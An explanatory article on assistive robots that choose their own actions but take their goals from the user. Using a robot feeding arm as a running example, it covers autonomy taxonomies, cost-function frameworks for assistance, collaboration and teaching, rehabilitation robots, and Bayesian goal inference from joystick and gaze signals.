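# Assistive robots that choose their own actions but take their goals from the person they help

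## What does it mean for a robot to act on its own but take its goal from a person?

Assistive robots help people do what they want to do. They include wheelchairs that steer themselves through a crowded room, robots that coach older adults through exercises after a stroke, and mechanical arms for people who have lost the use of their own. The engineers who build them work in fields that have little contact with one another, such as motion planning and rehabilitation medicine, and have lacked a common account of what assistance is.

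A person with a spinal cord injury is having dinner with friends at a restaurant, and a robot arm brings the food from the plate to the person's mouth. The person decides that it is time to eat, and perhaps that the potatoes come first. The arm's software works out how far to turn each joint, how to pick up a potato, and how to avoid a friend's elbow on the way up, because nobody could dictate all that and still enjoy the dinner.

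*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) uses this dinner as a running example in a general account of assistance. The four Carnegie Mellon roboticists describe an assistive robot as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal to a human partner". The partner, or user, chooses the goal, which is the state of the world the two of them should bring about, and the robot chooses its actions to reach that goal.

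An assistive robot can be autonomous in how it acts while taking its goal from the person it helps. This can sound contradictory because "autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", which suggests that an autonomous machine would not take orders.

### One goal for two agents

The set-up has at least one user $u$, a person closely involved who gives the robot signals, deliberately or not. It has at least one robot $r$, a machine with a body that can sense its surroundings, plan and act. User, robot and environment each have a state, and the three together make up a joint state:

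$$s_m = (s_r, s_u, s_e)$$

At the restaurant, $s_r$ covers the arm's position and whether there is food on its fork. The user's part, $s_u$, includes the position of the user's head and what the user knows and is thinking about. The plate and the water glass belong to $s_e$. The user picks actions $a_u$ from a set $A_u$, and the robot picks actions $a_r$ from a set $A_r$. Both change the same joint state, so each agent keeps changing the situation the other faces.

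In human-robot interaction generally, the user has a goal $g_u$ and the robot has a goal $g_r$, and these can differ. For example, when a delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement, each has the goal of getting past the other. Assistance is the special case in which the user alone sets a single goal, $g$, for both. The user's actions $a_u^1, \dots, a_u^t$ and the robot's actions $a_r^1, \dots, a_r^t$ have to bring about a joint state $s_m^g$ in which $g$ is true.

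Newman and colleagues offer this model as a vocabulary and do not require assistive systems to use it exactly. It has no cost function, probabilities, or rule for choosing $a_r$, and it assumes that the robot knows $g$. It also doesn't specify how much of the task the user and the robot each do. The user may only have to open their mouth, or the robot may do little more than steady the plate.

The suggested baseline for measuring help is how well the user does the task alone, and the robot should choose whatever improves most on that. This baseline is useful for someone with a mild tremor but very low for someone who cannot lift a fork, since almost any robot arm that delivers food will beat it, including a clumsy one that the user comes to hate. Under this account, the robot must also defer to the user's goal and independent actions, and preserving human autonomy is "paramount". Human autonomy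 is a person's ability to make decisions about their own life and have those decisions take effect.

Newman and colleagues place assistive robots between tools such as a white cane, whose user controls both its actions and its goals, and traditional robotics, which they say aims for systems with full control over both. The second description overstates how much control traditional robots have over their goals. An engineer sets a welding robot's goal before it starts work, for example. The contrast holds in a narrower sense, because nobody working next to the welding robot sets its goal while it runs, whereas a diner using an assistive arm sets its goal at the table and can change it a minute later.

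### A way of looking at a robot

*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) defines assistive robots as service robots that assist a user through physical or social interaction. It divides them into physically assistive robots, such as the eating arm, and socially assistive robots, such as a flowerpot-shaped robot that gives cues to older people in nursing homes.

Newman and colleagues call assistance a *perspective* on a robot instead of drawing such a boundary. One picks a person, treats that person's goal as the one to serve, and asks how well the robot serves it. The assessment of a classroom robot therefore depends on whether one picks the teacher or the pupil. They don't define assistance by benefit because people build every robot to assist somebody in a broad sense, so the definition would include every robot. To avoid the same problem, an earlier overview by Wandke narrowed the term to systems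 that bridge a gap between users and a technology they find unfamiliar or burdensome, but that would exclude a robot that does something useful for a person who understands it well.

The drawback of treating this as a perspective rather than a class of machines is that no one can be wrong about which machines it covers. It can only fail to be useful, and its proponents concede that it could apply to any technical artefact but is useful for only some. The case for it therefore has to rest on what it brings together.

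To make that case, they reviewed the literature. They started with 74 hand-picked papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of the annual Human-Robot Interaction conference, extracted search terms from them, and ran those terms on Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. They then refined the terms and searched again on 29 January 2021. Each search returned about 1,500 papers. They dropped papers from venues with fewer than two related papers, and papers more than five years old with ten or fewer citations, which left about 465. They cut these to 313 by reading titles and abstracts, and another pass left the "over 200" that they sorted. They kept only papers with both an assistive interaction with a user and a system capable of taking actions.

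The review shows that one vocabulary can cover wheelchairs, tutoring robots and surgical arms, which has some value in such a scattered field. It is weaker evidence that the perspective helps with robots not already considered assistive, because the reviewers used their own judgement of what was assistive to choose which papers to keep.

They sorted the papers along three axes: people, space and time. The people axis separates those the robot helps from those who are only present, like the friends at the table. The other two describe the actions the robot chooses for itself.

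### What the robot is free to choose

In this scheme, space means the part of the joint state that the robot changes. Suppose the goal is to eat what is on the plate. The robot can shine a light on a morsel that would be easy to pick up next, which changes only what the user knows. It can also guide the user's hand into a better position, or pick up the morsel and feed it to the user. Newman and colleagues call these acting on the brain, the body and the environment, respectively. The goal is the same each time, and any change to $s_m$ that makes it easier to reach can count as help.

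The reviewed papers show how widely this idea applies. A robot helps a person who has trouble bathing by moving them to the tub, since bringing the tub to them would be impractical. A robot that can see the pieces of a tangram puzzle guides a visually impaired player's hand to one that fits, so the player doesn't have to pick up and feel every piece. A headset helps a person tidy a room by displaying the best route, without moving any objects itself.

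Designers limit the robot's freedom by choosing what kind of help it gives. Shining a light on a potato doesn't help the diner with the spinal cord injury if they cannot move their hand to it, and Newman and colleagues make the designer responsible for matching the help to what the user can do. The arm's builders have decided that it will carry food before it reaches the restaurant. The robot then chooses which piece to pick up, how to grip it, what path to take, and often when to act.

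That last choice is the axis of time. A *reactive* robot acts on an explicit command. For example, an arm might do nothing until the user presses one button for food or another for water. A *proactive* robot acts without being asked. It might use a model of how people eat to estimate that the user is thirsty, then reach for the glass. In *simultaneous* assistance, the person and the robot act at the same time, as when two people carry a table.

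Teleoperation, the most manual form of reactive assistance, is a person's direct control of a robot's movements, for example with a joystick. This is hard work. In several of the reviewed studies, the robot arms that help people eat can move in seven independent ways but the joystick in only two, so a user who wants full control has to keep switching what the stick does. In shared autonomy, the user's commands and the robot's own commands together determine the movement, and an arbitration rule sets how much each command counts. Newman and colleagues class shared autonomy as simultaneous assistance.

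Reactive robots give the user more control and need little knowledge of the task, but they take attention the user might prefer to give to the conversation. Proactive robots save that effort but depend on the quality of their predictions, and a sudden unrequested movement near someone's face is unpleasant at best. Designers can combine the two approaches. One robot in the review, which serves smoothie ingredients, moves towards the fruit it predicts the customer will want next but waits for an explicit request before it grasps anything.

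Teleoperation fits the definition badly. Newman and colleagues discuss joystick control under reactive assistance, but an arm that moves only while the user pushes the stick chooses almost none of its own actions, which makes it closer to the white cane. It makes sense to treat autonomy in action as a matter of degree, and such an arm as a limiting case.

### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

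In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, distinguished two kinds of autonomy in software agents. He argued that autonomy is a relation, since an agent is always autonomous *from* someone or something. Executive autonomy is the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. Motivational autonomy, which he also calls goal autonomy, is the freedom to set one's own goals.

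An agent can also be autonomous in one respect and dependent in another. The restaurant arm chooses the fork's path but not what the diner eats. How much it decides also depends on how the diner words the goal. If the diner says "Help me eat," the arm picks the order of the food. If the diner says "Potatoes first," it still picks which piece of potato. If the diner says "That piece, slowly, from the left," it decides little more than the angles of its joints. In all three cases the user sets a goal and the robot has some executive autonomy, so the formula "autonomous in action, subordinate in goal" fits machines that behave very differently. The formula doesn't specify where the goal ends and the means begin, which the user decides by giving more or less detail.

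Castelfranchi thinks a robot with only executive autonomy is not autonomous, or not fully. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), a set of lecture slides, calls goal autonomy the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy. He was blunter in a commentary published a year later in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). A goal-autonomous system, he wrote, follows its own internal motives, and a system without them is just "executing" orders, with some freedom about when to act and by what means. Those two freedoms nearly match the axes of time and space, and by Castelfranchi's standard, what Newman and colleagues describe as autonomy in action is the lesser kind.

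Serving someone else's goal does not by itself make an agent less than autonomous, though. Suppose the arm breaks down and one of the friends feeds the diner instead. The friend now pursues the diner's goal, and remains as autonomous as before. Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption, and defines it for an agent $x$, another agent $y$ and a goal $p$:

$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}\big(x,\ p,\ \text{Bel}(x, \text{Goal}(y, p))\big)$$

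In words, $x$ adopts the goal $p$ from $y$ when $x$ has $p$ as a goal relative to the belief that $y$ has it. The "R" stands for that relativity. The friend wants the diner to eat the potatoes because the diner wants to, and stops wanting it once the diner has had enough. The friend adopts the goal out of a motive of their own, such as affection or the hope of a favour in return. Castelfranchi does not count a goal that someone writes into a system from outside as adopted, because the system has no real choice.

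The arm belongs with the second group because it has no motive for helping and can't decline. But its goal should have the same form as the friend's. The notation $s_m^g$ describes a single fixed $g$, so it doesn't allow for a diner who is full halfway through the meal. A robot that kept delivering potatoes because "eat the meal" was the goal at seven o'clock would still be choosing its own actions, but it would no longer be helping anyone. The robot has to hold its goal *since and until* the user does, in Castelfranchi's phrase, which means because the user has that goal and only for as long as they have it, even if nothing like friendship motivates the robot.

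The later paper *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes much the same distinction in different terms. It separates self-sufficiency, the ability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A good assistive robot is highly self-sufficient but not self-directed with respect to its user.

### Why one scale from manual to automatic is not enough

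Most engineers have nevertheless measured autonomy on a single scale. The best-known version is a list of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. According to the survey chapter *Autonomy*, the human does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggested action if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

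The restaurant arm is hard to place on a single scale of autonomy. It ranks near the top for choosing movements, since nobody approves or vetoes the path of the fork, but at the bottom for choosing what to eat. Averaging the two puts it somewhere in the middle, next to a machine that proposes a dish, waits for a yes, proposes a movement and waits again, though the two would be quite different to eat with. *Autonomy* reports a remedy from Miller and Parasuraman, who hold that such scales work best for each subtask separately and that a single overall level is really an average. One could therefore get the right answer by rating the arm on two scales, one for choosing goals and one for choosing movements.

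The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the single line for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he called the ten levels "mind-limiting" because they suggest that every gain in automation takes some control away from the human, and he admitted to having repeated the idea in a textbook. His alternative is a plane with human control on one axis and automation on the other. Surgical robots score high on both because they are highly automated and give surgeons finer control over an incision. A well-designed eating arm would also score high on both.

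Two axes are an improvement, but Shneiderman's "human control" is not the same as setting the goal. An airbag has high automation and low human control because it has to fire before anyone could intervene, yet it serves an end that nearly every passenger shares. In assistive robotics, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes kitchen robots that users command through an eye tracker and through EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At the lowest of three levels, users keep near-complete control of the task. At the highest, "full automation", they only select a food or drink, which sets the goal, and the robot does all the moving and handling.

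Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers to find out what the field means by "autonomy". In 238 papers, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those, about three quarters, meant the degree to which the robot runs without a human operator's involvement, which the taxonomy calls operational autonomy. Only three papers defined autonomy in terms of the robot's own pursuit of a goal, which the taxonomy calls intentional autonomy.

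The taxonomy by Kim and colleagues rates a robot's independence from its operator separately from its ability to pursue a goal. Older scales use a single line, on which 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm both need a busy operator, but only the swarm steers towards a goal. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and is not pursuing anything. An eating arm that responds to one press of a button scores high on both axes during the movement. Separating the axes may also explain why one study found that more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another found that it reduced trust. The first study seems to have varied how much the human intervened, and the second how capable the robot's thinking was.

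Non-deterministic autonomy is the entry in the taxonomy closest to executive autonomy. It is the degree to which the robot's behaviour is unspecified before it starts. A robot instructed to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has little of it, while one instructed to "navigate to the goal" has a lot.

None of the six forms of autonomy in the taxonomy specifies who set the goal. Kim and colleagues associate intentional autonomy with goals internal to the robot, but they require only that the robot represent its goal and use it to guide its actions. A game-playing robot that picks its moves to win qualifies, although a person presumably gave it that goal. They also quote the definition of robot autonomy from *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014), which proposed an influential set of levels. That definition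 covers any goal "either given to or created by the robot". Ignoring the source of the goal is sensible for many purposes, but for an assistive robot it erases the difference between an arm that brings the diner the food they want and an arm that chooses food to meet a nutritional goal of its own.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in medical care, recommends that a report on a robot state who sets its goals, who approves high-risk actions and who can override it, as well as what the robot can sense, plan and execute, because a single label hides these differences. The paper then places clinical robots on a single spectrum from low to high autonomy, with human involvement falling as autonomy rises.

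## How does assisting someone differ from collaborating with them or teaching them?

Two people carrying a table through a doorway share a goal, as do a physiotherapist and a patient relearning to reach for a cup, but both relationships differ somewhat from the one between the diner and the robot arm. Newman and colleagues took the idea that an assistant is the subordinate partner from *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012), which classifies such relationships by what each partner tries to minimize.

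The framework covers tasks in which two agents affect each other through touch and force, such as sawing, dancing or lifting a heavy load. It starts from a neuroscience finding that people moving on their own behave as if they were minimising a cost function made up of error and effort. Error is how far the hand or object is from where it should be, and effort is the energy or force used to move it. When there are two agents, each agent's cost function can include the other's error and effort as well as its own. Jarrassé and colleagues determine the relationship between the agents from their two cost functions.

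### Whose error and whose effort

Let $e_u$ and $w_u$ be the user's error and effort, and $e_r$ and $w_r$ the robot's. Without the squares and weights that the simulations in the paper use, the main relationships look like this:

| Relationship | The user minimises | The robot minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | $e_u + w_u$ | $e_r + w_r$ |
| Competition | $e_u + w_u - e_r - w_r$ | $e_r + w_r - e_u - w_u$ |
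| Collaboration | $e_u + w_u + e_r + w_r$ | $e_u + w_u + e_r + w_r$ |
| Assistance | $e_u + w_u$ | $e_u + w_u$ |
| Education | $e_u + w_u$ | $e_u + w_r$ |

Jarrassé and colleagues call assistance "master-slave". Co-activity suits tasks that divide into independent parts, such as painting different walls of a house, where neither painter needs to know what the other is doing. In a competition, each agent benefits from the other's difficulties. Changing the minus signs in the equations for competition to plus signs turns it into collaboration. Jarrassé and colleagues suggest this may be why people switch so easily from love to hate.

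We can test whether a relationship is asymmetric by swapping the two agents, exchanging $r$ and $u$ throughout, and seeing whether the structure changes. Collaboration does not change, because the sum contains the same four terms in a different order. In competition, the user and the robot exchange functions, so the pair of functions stays the same. Assistance does change, because both agents now minimise $e_r + w_r$, which describes a person working for a robot. Education also changes, because the robot becomes the pupil.

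In assistance, the user and robot minimise exactly the same cost function, but their roles are asymmetric because that function contains the user's error and effort, not the robot's. Checking whether two agents share a cost function is therefore not enough for this test. Assistance games, in which only the person knows the shared goal, later built on this shared cost function. Serving someone else also doesn't by itself make an agent subordinate. The framework includes mutual assistance, in which each partner looks after the other's costs, and swapping the partners leaves that arrangement unchanged.

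Jarrassé and colleagues group assistance and education together as cooperation, in which the partners settle their roles before the task and don't question them until it is over. Collaborators start without roles and work them out as they go. By this standard, many "collaborative robots", or cobots, do not collaborate. A cobot that helps a factory worker lift a load tracks the worker's movements and responds to them, so it is an assistant under this framework. Similarly, a robot arm built to beat people at arm wrestling isn't competing under this framework, because its controller reduces its own error without taking the opponent into account.

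Assistance in this sense doesn't require the robot to choose much. The category includes teleoperation, exoskeletons that amplify the wearer's strength, and even a robot that a teacher moves by hand while it records the motion. Newman and colleagues kept the robot subordinate to the person's goals but added that it chooses its own actions, so the joystick-driven arm fits poorly in their category, though it fits well in the older one.

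A real machine's cost functions can also be hard to identify. Jarrassé and colleagues class a device that keeps the user's hand out of forbidden regions as an assistant, because it supports the user and can't do the main task alone. They class Acrobot, a bone-surgery robot that keeps the surgeon's movements inside a planned region, as co-activity, because it has no information about the surgical task. Yet the two machines do nearly the same thing. In Newman and colleagues' view, both clearly assist, because they serve the user's goal, however little of it the controller represents.

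### A cup out of reach

Suppose a user wants a cup that is too far away. The robot can fetch it, slide it within reach, or do nothing while the user strains for it and falls short. Each option can be scored by adding up error and effort. A collaborating robot counts the error once, because it and the user want the same cup in the same hand.

| The robot's action | User's error | User's effort | Robot's effort | Assistant's cost | Teacher's cost | Collaborator's cost |
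|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup | 0 | 0 | 5 | **0** | 5 | 5 |
| Slide it within reach | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | **4** |
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The pure assistant counts only the user's error and effort, so it fetches the cup. The teacher counts the user's error and its own effort, so it slides the cup and leaves the rest to the user.

The collaborator also slides the cup, but for a different reason, which shows when the reach gets harder. If the user's effort after a slide rises from 2 to 4, sliding totals 6 for the collaborator and fetching still totals 5, so it fetches. The teacher's total for sliding is still 2 because its cost function leaves out the user's effort. It would slide the cup even if the user's effort were 40, as long as the user eventually reached it. A decent physiotherapist would not ignore a patient's effort, and a real training robot would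 need some term or limit for fatigue.

How much the teacher helps also depends on the weight $k$ that the designer gives to the teacher's effort. The penalty is $2k$ for sliding and 4 for doing nothing, so the teacher helps when $k$ is below 2 and leaves the user to struggle when $k$ is above 2.

The assistant has the opposite fault because it ignores its own effort. It would fetch the cup whether the effort was 5 or 500, and Jarrassé and colleagues warn that such a helper "may eventually lose all its energy". This is a serious objection for a human carer, whose exhaustion is bad in itself, but for a robot it is mostly an objection to planning one task at a time. An arm that drains its battery on errands before lunch can't feed the user at dinner, which counts as an error for the user. An assistant that adds up the user's errors and effort over the whole day therefore has a reason to save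 power, even if it gives its own effort no weight for its own sake.

### Why rehabilitation robots hold back

A robot that moves a stroke patient's arm perfectly may not help the patient recover. According to Jarrassé and colleagues, twenty years of robot-assisted therapy had shown that stroke survivors recover movement only when they actively try to move, and don't improve when they can rely on the robot. A therapist who helps a patient lift an arm gives less help as the patient recovers, just as an ideal teacher helps a pupil soon manage alone.

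Many rehabilitation robots have moved the patient's joints along a fixed path. Sawers and Ting (2014), in *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots*, report evidence from stroke and spinal cord injury that robots which constrain the joints too tightly do no better than traditional movement therapy, and sometimes do worse. This evidence counts against robots that take over the movement, but it doesn't establish that robots which help only as needed are better than an ordinary therapist. The case for robots that help only as needed rests more on the theory of how people learn to move.

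The education function suggests a way to build one. The robot repeats a movement with the patient and adjusts its help after each attempt so as to reduce both the error and its own effort. In a simplified version with a single number for the amount of help, $h_n$ on attempt $n$, the rule is:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + \alpha e_n - \gamma h_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the error on that attempt, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the robot responds to error, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its help fades. Suppose the robot is pushing with 10 newtons, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the patient starts to make the movement without error. The push drops to 8 newtons on the next attempt and 6.4 on the one after. If the patient tires and the error returns, the middle term increases the help again. The help stops changing when $\alpha e = \gamma h$, so if the robot is still helping at that point, some error remains for the patient to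 correct. Jarrassé and colleagues call this kind of robot "lazy" and consider that a good quality.

A teacher that tries to make the pupil work by doing little itself does not always succeed. In one simulation, two people held the same one-kilogram object and had to move it two metres along a line. When the pupil cared about reaching the target, the teacher exerted 0.75 times as much effort as the pupil, measured as squared force summed over the movement. When the pupil cared little about the target and a lot about saving energy, the teacher exerted 3.59 times as much, though its cost function was the same. In a separate simulation of assistance, the assistant exerted 2.7 times as much effort as the person it was helping. The weights differ between these runs, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the second teacher clearly got little work out of the pupil, since it did a larger share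 than the assistant did.

The cost function $e_u + w_r$ has no term for learning. It could equally describe a robot that has a weak motor and a small battery and isn't designed to help anyone recover. Limiting the robot's effort can substitute for teaching when the patient wants to finish the movement and will supply the remaining effort, but it works poorly when the patient is content to let the robot move them.

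The other term, the pupil's error, may also be wrong. Sawers and Ting cite research in which people learned more when their errors were larger or their movements more varied. A therapist might therefore push against the patient to increase the error, which an agent that minimises $e_u$ would not do. Flipping the sign of the error term gives the robot a cost of $-e_u + w_r$, but anyone using only the formula would then classify this therapist as an opponent.

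Telling assistance from teaching requires looking beyond a single movement. Sawers and Ting describe assistance as an end-solution to an impairment, like a device the person will keep using, and education as training for what the person will later do without the partner. The review *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* similarly separates improving what a pair can do together from improving what one of them can do alone. Whether the robot should hold back depends on which of these goals the user has. Sliding a cup only halfway is mediocre assistance if the user wants to drink their tea now, but good assistance if they want to be able to pick up a cup by themselves in the spring.

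This is why Newman and colleagues can class stroke-coaching robots as assistive and Jarrassé and colleagues can class them as educational without disagreeing much. It also means that a designer can't choose between the two functions by looking at the task. Practice with a fork won't help the diner whose spinal cord injury is permanent, so a robot arm that holds back help is just assisting badly. A stroke patient may want help drinking from a cup and, an hour later, need to practice lifting the same cup.

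### The case for more equal partners

Some joint tasks go badly when one partner only follows. Jarrassé and colleagues give the example of a handshake, where a weak, passive hand feels strange to hold. Fixed roles are also awkward when a person and a robot carry a table, because the robot can see a step that the person walking backwards can't. In the simulation with the one-kilogram object, two collaborators shared the effort about equally and reached the target sooner than an assistant and the person it served, with similar total force.

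By 2012, only a handful of projects had gone beyond fixed roles. Jarrassé and Burdet returned to the subject with Vittorio Sanguineti in *Slaves no longer* (2014), which reviews how robots and people divide roles in physical tasks. They suggest that research on pairs of humans could make it possible to use robots for jobs that need continuous physical contact with a person.

In the studies Sawers and Ting collected, two people moving something together typically did as well as or better than either did alone. They often specialised without being told to, with one starting the movement and the other stopping it, and they tended to push harder than they would have alone. But most of these experiments left the roles open and used simple tasks, in which participants held a handle and followed a target on a screen. In therapy the roles are set from the start, and a whole-body task such as walking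 makes very different demands. The results support letting a robot share the lead when it helps someone carry furniture, but only weakly support letting it do so with a patient.

The simplest way to make roles flexible is to blend them. *Human-Robot Haptic Joint Actions* proposes, as a speculative model, that each partner has one control law for leading, $L$, and another for following, $F$, and acts on a mixture:

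$$c(t) = \lambda(t)\,L + \big(1 - \lambda(t)\big)\,F$$

The partner leads when $\lambda$ is 1 and follows when it is 0. Since $\lambda$ can take any value in between and change at any moment, nobody has to fix the roles before the task. The formula doesn't specify what should make $\lambda$ change.

*Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control* uses game theory to model the person and robot as two players, and adjusts the robot's role according to the force between them. If the person exerts no force, the robot leads and completes the task by itself. If the person keeps pushing hard, the robot yields and follows. Moderate forces produce mixed roles.

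More recent controllers also model how the person reasons about the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) treats the interaction as a differential game, in which two players continuously change a shared state and each tries to minimize their own cost function. The players reason to a limited depth. Roughly, a level-0 player acts as if alone, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 partner, and so on. The robot computes a set of these behaviours in advance, then estimates during the task which one fits the person's recent behaviour and adjusts its assistance. An earlier method relied on a model of the person computed beforehand, whereas this one can adapt to someone who starts out ignoring the robot and learns to work with it.

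Collaborative control uses conversation to make the human and the robot more equal partners. Terrence Fong and Charles Thorpe at Carnegie Mellon, with Charles Baur at the Swiss university EPFL, introduced it in 1999 for driving vehicles remotely. Their robot treats the human operator as a peer with useful knowledge and asks them questions. For example, a vehicle that finds its path blocked can ask whether to go left or right. If no answer comes, it carries on with its own plan, so it has to be able to look after itself. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the robot can interrupt the human and treats the reply as one more piece of information to consider.

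### Leading the movement and setting the goal

Most of these systems change who leads the movement without changing the goal, so the robot gains executive autonomy but no goal autonomy. In the simulated collaboration, both agents hold the same object and have the same target, so their errors are always equal and they divide only the effort. In collaborative control, the human still sets the overall goals and the robot has some freedom in how to carry them out. A vehicle that asks "left or right?" questions an instruction without proposing a different destination.

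There are exceptions, and the cost functions help to locate them. Suppose the user wants the table against the wall, at position 0, and the robot has a target of its own one metre away, at position 1. A pure assistant ignores its own target and puts the table at 0. A collaborator counts both errors, and if it squares them, as the simulations do, it minimises

$$x^2 + (x - 1)^2$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.5$. The table ends up half a metre from the wall, where nobody wanted it. Here equality has changed who sets the goal, because the robot's error counts for something even when it differs from the user's. An assistive robot can therefore collaborate in the sense of Jarrassé and colleagues only if $e_r$ is the user's error under another name.

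Two agents do no better when each pursues its own target. Jarrassé and colleagues also simulated this case, with one agent stronger than the other. The stronger agent dragged the object to its own target with forces of up to 7 newtons, and the movement took over 20% longer than under the other arrangements. After the object arrived, the two kept pushing against each other with about half a newton each. A robot arm is often stronger than its user, so it matters that the arm pushes toward the user's target.

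Collaborative control comes closer to the line between assistance and collaboration when the robot may reject the operator's answer. In some versions, the robot assesses the operator's commands and looks for its own solution if it rates them as unhelpful or malicious. A robot that refuses to turn left because there is a ditch there is still driving to the operator's destination, but if it can reject the destination, the operator is only an adviser.

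Controllers that use force to decide who leads can stop assisting without any such judgement. Under the rule in *Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control*, the robot takes the lead and completes the task when the person exerts no force. This helps if the person is tired and wants the robot to finish. But if the eating arm followed this rule and the diner let go of the joystick because they were full, the arm would deliver another potato, because the measured force would be zero in both cases.

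## How can a robot act for a goal it has to infer?

When a diner isn't moving the joystick, they may be full, tired, talking to a friend, or happy with where the fork is going, and the robot receives the same zero input in every case. In the model by Newman and colleagues, the robot is given the goal $g$, but a robot arm in real use usually has to estimate the goal from signals about as uninformative as this one, and move before the estimate is certain.

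### Why users don't state the whole goal

The mismatch between a joystick's two or three directions of movement and a robot arm's six or seven comes from users' physical limits as well as from the hardware. Argall explains in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines* that a motor impairment limits how much a person can signal, how strongly and for how long, and that severe paralysis can leave a person unable to use even a two-axis joystick.

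*Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) describes a typical set of modes for people who can use a joystick. The joystick moves the robot's hand forwards and sideways in the first mode, lifts and turns it in the second, and tilts and rolls it in the third. Getting a fork into a potato at the right angle can take all three modes.

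*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) argues that guessing the goal from the user's movements is often faster than having the user pick an object from a menu, and that it lets the user switch to another object partway through. According to Argall, people who rely on assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible, which is another reason to let them keep steering with the joystick and have the robot do the rest. No interface helps with the parts of a goal that the user hasn't thought about. A diner who says "potatoes first", for example, may have no preference about which potato.

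### From a push to a belief

Suppose the plate holds a carrot on the left, a piece of potato in the middle and another piece of potato on the right. The robot has no idea which one the diner wants, so each starts with a probability of one third. The diner pushes the stick to the left. People who want the carrot make that push 60% of the time, people who want the middle potato 30%, and people who want the right-hand potato 10%. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief about the goal:

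$$p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\,p(g')}$$

Here $u$ is the push, $p(g)$ is the belief before it, and the sum underneath makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

| Morsel | Before any push | Likelihood of the push | After one push | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot (left) | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Potato (middle) | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Potato (right) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

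The beliefs after one push match the likelihoods only because the morsels started out equal and these three likelihoods happen to add up to 1. For the second push, the robot again multiplies each belief by its likelihood, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each product by their sum, 0.46.

The likelihoods come from a model of how people steer. The usual one assumes that users are roughly efficient, so they make a push less often the more it would cost them:

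$$p(u \mid x, g) \propto \exp\big(-Q_g(x, u)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the arm's current position, and $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of making push $u$ now and then continuing sensibly to goal $g$. A push to the left has a lower cost if the person wants the carrot than if they want the right-hand potato. Engineers can learn the costs from recordings of people steering the arm, or guess them. In their experiment, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used a simple cost that stayed constant far from the target and fell linearly close to it.

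The calculation treats each push as independent evidence. If the diner leans on the stick for a moment and the controller samples it 30 times a second, five identical readings in a sixth of a second raise the carrot's probability to 0.97, even though the diner made only one decision, which may have been a mistake. A designer has to flatten the likelihoods or sample less often to keep the robot from becoming certain of the goal after one brief movement.

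The robot's guess also depends on how far back it looks. The simplest method, which Dragan and Srinivasa call amnesic prediction, picks whichever goal is nearest to where the user has steered the hand. Suppose the fork has travelled 10 cm and is now 6 cm from a carrot and 12 cm from a potato. Amnesic prediction picks the carrot. But if the carrot was only 9 cm from where the fork started, a diner who wanted it would be taking a 16 cm route to reach it. If the potato was 21 cm from the start, the route to it through the fork's present position is 22 cm, only 1 cm longer than the direct route. A robot that remembers the starting point therefore guesses the potato.

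This shortcut can mislead the robot once it starts helping, because it treats the whole path as the user's doing when part of it is the robot's. If the robot has been drifting towards the carrot, it takes that drift as evidence that the diner wants the carrot, and grows more confident because of its own movement. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the robot's belief about the goal from the user's inputs alone.

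### Adding gaze and speech

People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze can reveal the goal earlier than their hand movements can. If two signals are independent once the goal is fixed, and the goals started out equally likely, the robot can multiply the probabilities that the signals give each goal and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the joystick gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the diner's gaze gives, say, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the combined probabilities are about 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03, and the middle potato replaces the carrot as the most likely goal.

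Knowing the goal early helps the robot only in the middle of the movement. While the fork is far away and all three morsels lie ahead, the robot should move forwards whichever one the diner wants. Close to the plate, the diner has to push the stick left or right, which reveals the goal just when the robot needs it. In between, the diner may still be pushing straight ahead because the stick controls only one thing at a time, but a robot that knew the goal could already be moving sideways too.

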